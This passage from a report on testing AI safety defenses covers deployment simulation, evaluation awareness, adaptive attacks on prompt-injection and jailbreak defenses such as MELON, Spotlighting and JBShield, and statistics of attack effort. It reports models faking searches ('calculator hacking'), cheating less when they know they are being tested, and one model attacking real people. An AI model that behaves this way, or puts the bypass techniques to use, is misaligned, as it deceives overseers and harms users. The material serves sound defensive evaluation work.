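They first compared the simulation with a test made up of difficult prompts, which had caused misbehavior in the past. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), while the test did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from the GPT-5.4 predictions. Three of the test's six misses were for extremist content, where it found no failures in either the old model or the new one and so couldn't predict a change.

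The assumption that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better than the previous model's real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those, but a developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

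OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Calculator hacking | Cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Previous model, real use | 11.0 |
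| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, real use | 35.2 |

The forecast implied that calculator hacking would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the model still behaved very differently from how it had in real use. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

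A developer could test a defense the same way, by replaying the same conversations with and without it. Both sets of responses should come from the simulation. If the defended system's responses were simulated and the undefended system's were real, a flaw in the simulation could look like an effect of the defense, as might have happened with calculator hacking.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that appears in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. In the running example, the failure rate is one in 250,000 without the defense and one in 2.5 million with it, both below this limit. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, a form of importance sampling.

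Replaying old conversations also assumes that people will use the new system much as they used the old one. That is reasonable for a defense users rarely notice, but less so for one that refuses many requests and leads people to rephrase them. The simulation generates only one response per conversation, so it doesn't show what users would do next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

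AI agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an untested model act on real systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. They then had a judge model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge wrongly picked the simulated record 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had these materials, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

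Outside testers can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so newer public conversations might work better.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test results can be misleading. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model could appear harmless during a test and act differently after release. It expects this to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

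Realistic conversations seem to make tests much harder for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a safety test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others would oversee or grade it.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Mentioned being in a safety test | Metagaming |
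|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developers, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The model often recognized these tests from simple clues, such as an exam-like format. The figures for mentions and metagaming cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so it may have suspected a test more often than they indicate.

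The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening. Monitors typically read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so this weakening could make evaluation awareness harder to measure.

A model can also suspect a test without changing its behavior, so Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for a link between suspicion and behavior. In 43% of the test conversations, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or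 by how much.

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude models worked on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it suggests that the effect can be large and can change between versions.

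Evaluation awareness can therefore make a useless defense look good. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognizes a test and 34% of the time otherwise. Retraining raises the share of tests the model recognizes from 20% to 90% but leaves both rates unchanged. The measured cheating rate would fall from 28.6% to 9.7%, although the model would cheat as often as before in real use. Conversely, if the model recognizes every test and behaves well in it both before and after retraining, a defense that works in real use will appear to do nothing.

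Testers should measure how often each system recognizes that it is being tested, and run the comparison both with and without an explicit statement that it is a test. If the defense's apparent benefit depends heavily on that statement, the result may not hold in real use.

Bad behavior in a test is still a warning sign even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

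## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defense

Sampling can estimate a fixed failure rate, but attackers change their inputs when they meet a new defense. Testers therefore evaluate a defense with adaptive attacks, which they design or optimize against that particular defense.

### What makes an attack adaptive

An attack can be strong without being adaptive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the string-search attack mentioned earlier, can make about 256,000 queries for a single string. If testers run it unchanged against a new filter, it searches only for strings that make the model comply, whether or not the filter would block them. An adaptive version would also favor strings that the filter rates as harmless.

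*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why testing a defense with attacks borrowed from earlier work is not enough. Researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defenses, so they may fail against a new one even if it is easy to break in another way. The paper advises developers to ask which attacks could possibly defeat their defense, then show that each one fails.

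They also advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Developers can still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker defeat it. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from a hidden instruction, so MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to find injections that would get past MELON, and it succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense. When they gave the search a description of MELON, it found injections that took effect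 only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes another defense against prompt injection, clearly states what its attacker knows and can do. The attacker gets a written description of the defense, can see which actions it blocked, and has 200 attempts per test case.

### How defenses for image classifiers kept failing

Much of this advice comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image with a change too small for a person to notice. To find the change, the attacker usually follows the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

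In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven removed the gradient, randomized it or otherwise made it useless. Standard attacks, which rely on the gradient, then failed, but the images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers worked around the faulty gradients, for example by replacing them with approximations, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

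Adversarial training resisted attacks better. One classifier trained this way still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, and the results did not contradict its developers' claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still resists adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against other types of attack, and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

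Developers then began to run adaptive tests themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen recent defenses they studied, most of which added no robustness. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

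AI agents can now do some of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this work could not be automated, because each attack needs careful tuning to its target. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with full access to a model invented new attack algorithms. Against the safety model GPT-OSS-Safeguard, these succeeded on up to 80% of a set of weapons-related requests, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The researchers think every new defense should face at least this kind of automated attack.

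### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is faulty. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list checks that help testers tell which. The table adapts some of these checks to language models.

| What testers should see | Likely problem if they don't |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds when the defense is off | The attack doesn't work at all |
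| Success rises as the attacker's budget grows | The search is stuck |
| Success eventually levels off | Testers stopped too early |
| Attackers with more access do at least as well | The attack uses the extra access badly |
| The adaptive attack does at least as well as older ones | Testers adapted it badly |

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a published image defense, Sabre, that failed the budget check. The defended classifier was more accurate under an attack with 100 steps than under one with a single step, although extra steps should only help an attacker. Fixing one line of faulty code was enough to break the defense.

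The last check matters in a test of Progent, a defense that uses fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions an agent may take. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The low rate is encouraging, but an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed set is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they used a weak model and a single handwritten attack template.

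Testers should also compare attacks goal by goal, because the average success rate across attacks can be far below what an attacker achieves by trying them all, as it was for the 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a goal as achieved if any of the attacks achieves it.

Language models are more complicated to test because a judge must decide whether an attack succeeded, which can't be determined just by checking for a wrong label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could use the same judge as the defense's filter. The filter would block every answer the judge considers harmful, so the defense would get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses.

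Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every check on their list.

### The twelve-defense study

Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that researchers working on language models were repeating the old mistakes, by testing defenses on fixed lists of prompts or with generic attacks on small budgets. To attack the twelve defenses mentioned earlier, they used four families of methods:

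- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal calculations to choose which words or characters to change.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that come closer to success.
- **Search** has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts.
- **Human red-teaming** drew more than 500 participants, who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the best automated result.

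| Defense | How it works | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
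| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

The change was most striking for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, where attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with a fixed list and over 95% of the time with the adaptive search. Both defenses direct the model's attention to the user's task. Successful injections bypassed them by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's.

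These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested different defenses with different benchmarks and attacks. They checked every successful attack by hand, since automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring. One attacker got high scores just by repeating a target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Because this compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

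### Repairing a broken defense

JBShield is a defense that developers could repair and test again. It looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers reported that in some settings attacks had a 0% success rate, even when modified to target JBShield. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried to break the defense on the model Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests and full knowledge of how it works.

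Derya and Sunar's first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse. It succeeded on six requests, because JBShield detected nearly all the others. Their second attack suppressed the harmful-content signal and succeeded on 47 requests. The jailbreak signal was still strong every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both signals. Their final attack combined the two approaches and also succeeded on 47. They report the last two results as 50% and 53.4% because they leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. Over all 100 requests, both success rates are 47%.

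Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called RTV. It measures activity related to refusal at three layers of the model and five positions in the prompt, and blocks prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless requests nor plainly harmful ones. RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. Because that attack was designed for JBShield, the researchers wrote new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded on seven of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many search steps.

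Seven successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%. The researchers limited each search to 600 steps, and the average search used 515, so many probably reached the limit. A longer search might succeed more often, although the successful ones took only 181 steps on average. RTV's own developers ran the test, and they used only one model.

RTV also did worse than JBShield against some older attacks. It missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests in natural language, while JBShield missed 23%. Some of the missed prompts might not have produced a harmful answer, but an attacker facing RTV would have good reason to try PAIR, so the 7% is probably not the worst case.

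The results also depend on how many false alarms a developer will accept. RTV detected all 164 prompts when its false-alarm rate was 5%, which would be high for a public chatbot. At a 1% rate, it missed 19% of the prompts.

### Does a successful attack make a defense worthless?

It is tempting to dismiss any defense that an adaptive attacker has broken:

1. An adaptive attacker with a large budget achieved most of its goals against the defense.
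2. The attackers the defense will face in real use have similar knowledge, access and resources.
3. Attackers who can get past the defense will do so.
4. Therefore the defense prevents almost no harm.

Premise 1 is often true, but the attack has to fall within the defense's threat model. Suppose a developer claims that a filter protects a model that users can use only through a website. An attack that requires access to the model's weights might reveal something useful, but it would not refute the claim.

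Premise 2 is often doubtful. The search attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, while a real attacker might learn only that a prompt had failed. Hiding information can help the defender. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 92% of one attacker's attempts when the attacker could see the model's written reasoning, and 100% when it could not. But secrecy may not help much, given the 76% success rate against MELON.

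Premise 3 ignores the cost of an attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes possible attacks from feasible ones and argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Someone who expects to make a few dollars by hijacking an AI agent will not spend thousands on computing.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. Breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has. But they would not count a defense as secure if, for example, anyone could break it in 24 hours by renting a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

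This is a good reason not to call the defense secure, but it does not show that the defense is worthless. A day of computing is a small obstacle for someone who wants to build a weapon or can use one jailbreak for thousands of requests, but it could stop most people who are merely curious. The argument against the defense is therefore strongest when a single success would be a disaster or when attackers can share what they find.

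Developers need to run an adaptive attack on the complete system as well as on each layer. Rando and colleagues discuss some researchers' hope that several imperfect layers will be enough, but Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors.

Even a completely broken defense may be based on a good idea. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they defeated might still improve robustness. For example, RTV reads the model's internal activity, as JBShield does, but was much harder to break with the same type of attack.

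### Attacks that separate strong systems from weak ones

A test result is informative only if the attack would probably have gone differently against a stronger or weaker system. To measure this, Kaur extends the earlier likelihood ratio for clean test results to attacks of any kind. Let *q₁* be the probability that an attack breaks a weak system, meaning one with an unacceptable risk, and let *q₀* be the probability that it breaks a strong one. If the attack fails, testers should multiply the odds that the system is weak by

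(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*).

Kaur measures the evidence from a failed attack in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

|log₂[(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]|.

The table uses Kaur's rates, which are illustrative, not measured. It assumes that testers initially think there is a 50% chance that the system is weak.

| Breaks weak systems | Breaks strong systems | Evidence from one failure | Chance the system is weak after a failed attack | Chance after a successful attack |
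|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

All three attacks have the same success rate against weak systems, so that rate alone doesn't show how informative they are. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against weak systems and 85% of the time against strong ones, five failures provide 2.92 bits of evidence that the system is strong. A single failure provides more evidence than that if the attack's success rates are 90% against weak systems and 10% against strong ones. An attack that breaks strong and weak systems equally often provides no evidence about which kind the testers are facing.

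Successful attacks can also tell us only so much about a defense, as the last column shows. If an attack breaks nearly everything, its success proves that a defense can be broken but not that it is worse than others. The human red-teamers in the twelve-defense study beat every challenge, so their success rate cannot show which defenses were stronger.

In Kaur's formula, a whole campaign counts as one trial. If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last, counting every prompt as a trial would exaggerate the evidence a hundredfold. For a second trial, testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and use nothing from the first.

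*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test clearly distinguished the filter from the other defenses, but the attacker learned from its earlier attempts, so the 15,000 attacks are equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

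A campaign that distinguishes well between unsafe and safe systems can still be very efficient. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system (*q₁*) and a 10% chance against an acceptably safe one (*q₀*). If it fails, that provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results on a fixed test meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. However, the two rates are hard to estimate. Testers can estimate *q₁* with a positive control, but for *q₀* they need a system they already know to be acceptably safe. If they can only put an upper limit on *q₀*, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

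Kurakin and colleagues' results show how the choice of attacker affects a comparison. They built 100 scenarios in which an injection is meant to make an AI agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The unwanted actions were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model could not resist just by recognizing something dangerous. In each scenario, 16 attacking agents shared notes and could make up to 320 queries in total. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted, with Google's external defenses for the Gemini models switched off.

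| Target | Weakest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios, but testers who used only the weakest attacker would have concluded that the model was completely robust. The strongest attacker's success rate was still rising when the testers increased the budget from 150 queries to the maximum, so a longer attack might have succeeded more often.

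Suppose testers want to know whether an unlabeled model is Gemini 3.7 Flash or the more robust Gemini 4 Argon. By Kaur's formula, a failed attack on one scenario provides 0.34 bits if the attacker is the weakest one, 1.49 bits if it is the strongest one limited to 150 queries, and 3.46 bits if it is the strongest one at full budget. But the strongest attacker at full budget can't distinguish Kimi K3 from Gemini 3.6 Flash, because it broke both in 99% of scenarios. For that pair, a failure by the weakest attacker would provide about 0.9 bits. These numbers are rough because each rate comes from only 100 scenarios.

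Testers who don't know how strong a defense is can use attackers of several strengths and record the results at several budgets. Comparisons are usually most useful when the attackers' success rates are not all close to 0% or 100%.

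## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Some systems took minutes to break and others took many hours, so measuring effort can distinguish a strong defense from a weak one even when both eventually fail. Effort also matters in practice because a real attacker may give up, run out of money or get caught before succeeding.

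### Units of effort

| Unit | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Skilled human work | How many people have the skill |
| Queries | How much attack traffic the developer could notice | Thinking between queries |
| Money | Labor, computing and access on one scale | Prices that fall over time |
| Skill | Who could carry out the attack | Differences within a level, such as "expert" |
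| Access | What the attacker must see or control | How hard that access is to get |

The same attack can look hard in one of these units and easy in another. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack used about 660,000 queries, far more than a person could type by hand, but it cost only about $330, which almost anyone could afford.

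How much an attacker can achieve in an hour depends on their access to the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company showed government red-teamers its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An outsider who learns only that a prompt failed would probably need more time to find the same weakness. A figure such as "seven hours" is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also describe the attacker's skill, tools and access, and what counted as success.

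### Safe ratings and the Common Criteria

Safe makers have long accepted that a burglar with enough time can open any safe. Burglary ratings under the American standard UL 687 combine a time, a set of tools and a definition of success. A safe rated TL-30 has to resist expert testers for 30 minutes while they use tools such as drills, grinders and power saws. A TRTL-30 safe has to resist cutting torches as well. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, and they succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a specified size.

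The European standard EN 1143-1 goes further and assigns points to each tool. Testers multiply the minutes they use a tool by a coefficient that is higher for more powerful tools, then add a fixed number of points for the tool itself. A safe that withstands a powerful tool for ten minutes can therefore earn as many points as a safe that withstands a simple tool for much longer.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, uses a similar score called attack potential. Evaluators calculate it by adding up points for five factors. The table gives the main values from version 3.1 of the evaluation method.

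| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 19 for over six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialized, 7 if custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

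An attack that scores 0 to 9 points requires only "basic" potential, and one that scores 25 or more requires potential "beyond high". Suppose an expert breaks a chatbot in seven hours, using public information, an ordinary account and a laptop. The attack scores six points, all for expertise, so the chatbot would not pass even at the lowest level.

The points are a convention, and nobody has shown that needing an expert is equivalent to needing any particular number of weeks. Jailbreaks are also easy to copy once found, unlike cutting open a safe, so testers need to report the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Smart card evaluators already score the two separately under the Common Criteria.

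### When some attackers never succeed

Many red-teamers stop before they succeed, so testers can't simply compare average times to success. For those who stop, testers know only that success would have taken longer than the time already spent. Statisticians call such observations censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Leaving out the people who failed makes a defense look weaker than it is, and counting their stopping times as successes does too. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each person's data for as long as that person kept trying. If *dᵢ* people succeed at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* people were still trying just before then, the estimated share who would not yet have succeeded by time *t* is

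*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d₁*/*n₁*)(1 − *d₂*/*n₂*)…,

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which someone succeeded. Plotted against time, this is called a survival curve. The table works through an invented test with ten red-teamers.

| Hours worked | Still trying | What happens | Estimated share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | One succeeds | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | Two give up | 90% |
| 20 | 7 | One succeeds | 77% |
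| 25 | 6 | One gives up | 77% |
| 30 | 5 | One succeeds | 62% |
| 40 | 4 | The test ends | 62% |

The ten red-teamers worked 260 hours in total and had three successes, or about 87 hours of work for each success. Based on the survival curve, an estimated 62% of such red-teamers would still have failed after 40 hours. Averaging only the successes gives 18 hours, which makes the system look easier to break.

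The method assumes that people who gave up had the same prospects as those who continued. If they gave up because they were stuck, the curve overestimates how many would have succeeded. Paying red-teamers for a fixed number of hours, whether or not they make progress, would reduce this problem.

To measure what a defense adds, testers can draw one curve with it and one without, then compare them with a log-rank test, the standard test for survival curves. Its power depends on the number of successes and not directly on the number of people. If the defense multiplies the chance of success in each hour by *h*, and testers divide the effort equally, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

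4 × 6.18 / (ln *h*)²

successes in total. For a defense that halves the hourly chance, that is about 52.

### Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming

Few red-teaming campaigns come close to that number. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic counted 183 active participants. Participants were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

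Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The range is wide because they inferred the hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against participants' own reports. No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's.

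One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let participants receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. It makes sense to exclude this report when estimating how good the classifiers are, but it should count as a successful attack when estimating how hard the whole system was to break, because an attacker would not care which part had failed.

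If it is excluded, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to prompts, and gives a 95% upper bound of one success per 1,573 hours. At the low end of the estimated effort, the bound would be one per 1,081 hours. Both bounds apply only to similar people with similar rewards, and to a prototype that refused far more ordinary traffic than later versions.

A public challenge later in 2025 did produce a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. According to AISI, people spent over 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers, and one attack fully succeeded. Chance could easily explain the difference between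 one success in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured attack effort mainly in queries when they compared Anthropic's newer classifier designs with the original. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the original classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

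This gap could easily be chance. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and every discovery was independent. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so each of the 15 discoveries had a 24.5% chance of being made on it. The expected number is 3.7, and the probability of two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

If the exchange classifier were no better than the original, a gap at least this large in its favor would therefore arise about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for its discovery rate runs from about a twentieth of the original's rate to twice that rate. One skilled person can find several related attacks, so the discoveries were probably not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further.

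The table applies the same calculation to all three newer designs.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Queries per vulnerability | Probability of so few if no better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.25 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.11 |
| Final design with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.15 |

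None of the three comparisons is convincing alone, but all favor the newer designs. Pooling the newer designs gives eight discoveries in 993,000 queries and lowers the probability to about 0.045. That is modest evidence that the newer designs were harder to break under the test conditions, although pooling them after seeing the results makes it weaker than it looks.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one vulnerability in the final design but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions. Red-teamers had found four universal jailbreaks in the original system, but if the two systems were equally weak, there would still be a 37% chance of all four being found in the original. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,736 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one universal jailbreak per 579 hours.

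Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the discoveries took. The single discovery against the final design took 30 hours, which they note was the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a minimum depends on the number of discoveries. The fastest of 13 will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong. Averages can mislead too, because they cover only the people who succeeded. The published totals don't show how many hours each unsuccessful person spent, so readers cannot draw survival curves from them.

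A footnote shows how much the result depends on who is attacking. No one in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 569,000 queries therefore measured only how hard the system was to jailbreak for people in the program.

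### What else can change the effort

An attacker's skill can matter more than the difference between two defenses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks built from 67 known techniques, using 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had chosen. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

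| Model | Universal among random combinations | Universal among the expert's combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work as a beginner's on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. If testers had assigned the expert to one model and the beginner to the other, they could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

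Red-teamers also learn between rounds. If the same people attack an old defense and then a new one, their experience makes the new one look weaker. But developers may train the new defense on attacks from the first round, which makes it look stronger against people who reuse their old methods.

Changes in the rules can have similar effects. Between its 2026 tests, Anthropic changed the rewards and questions and stopped charging red-teamers' queries against a limited credit. Free queries may encourage people to send more of them per idea, which would lower the discovery rate per query even if the defense were no better. Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. This filter is sensible, but it makes the measured effort depend partly on the defense being tested.

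Testers can avoid most of these problems by assigning red-teamers to the defended and undefended systems at random, in the same weeks and for the same rewards. If only a few experts are available, each can attack both systems, with half starting on the defended one. Including one unchanged system in every round also helps. If the red-teamers break it faster each time, they have improved, and testers can allow for that when judging the new defense.

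### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues, who work at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, converted their results into dollars. Roughly, they multiply the price of a query by the number of queries needed to check a candidate jailbreak and by the number of candidates an attacker would try before finding one that works. The answer depends heavily on how the imagined attacker works. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, three methods give very different costs:

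- $24, if the total cost of the search is divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, as in FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)
- $206, for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, runs a full check of about 100 requests on the promising ones, and gains less from near-duplicates
- $954, for an attacker who runs the full check on every candidate

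The first figure is low partly because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are not ten separate chances to find one. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the costs changed but the ranking of the models did not.
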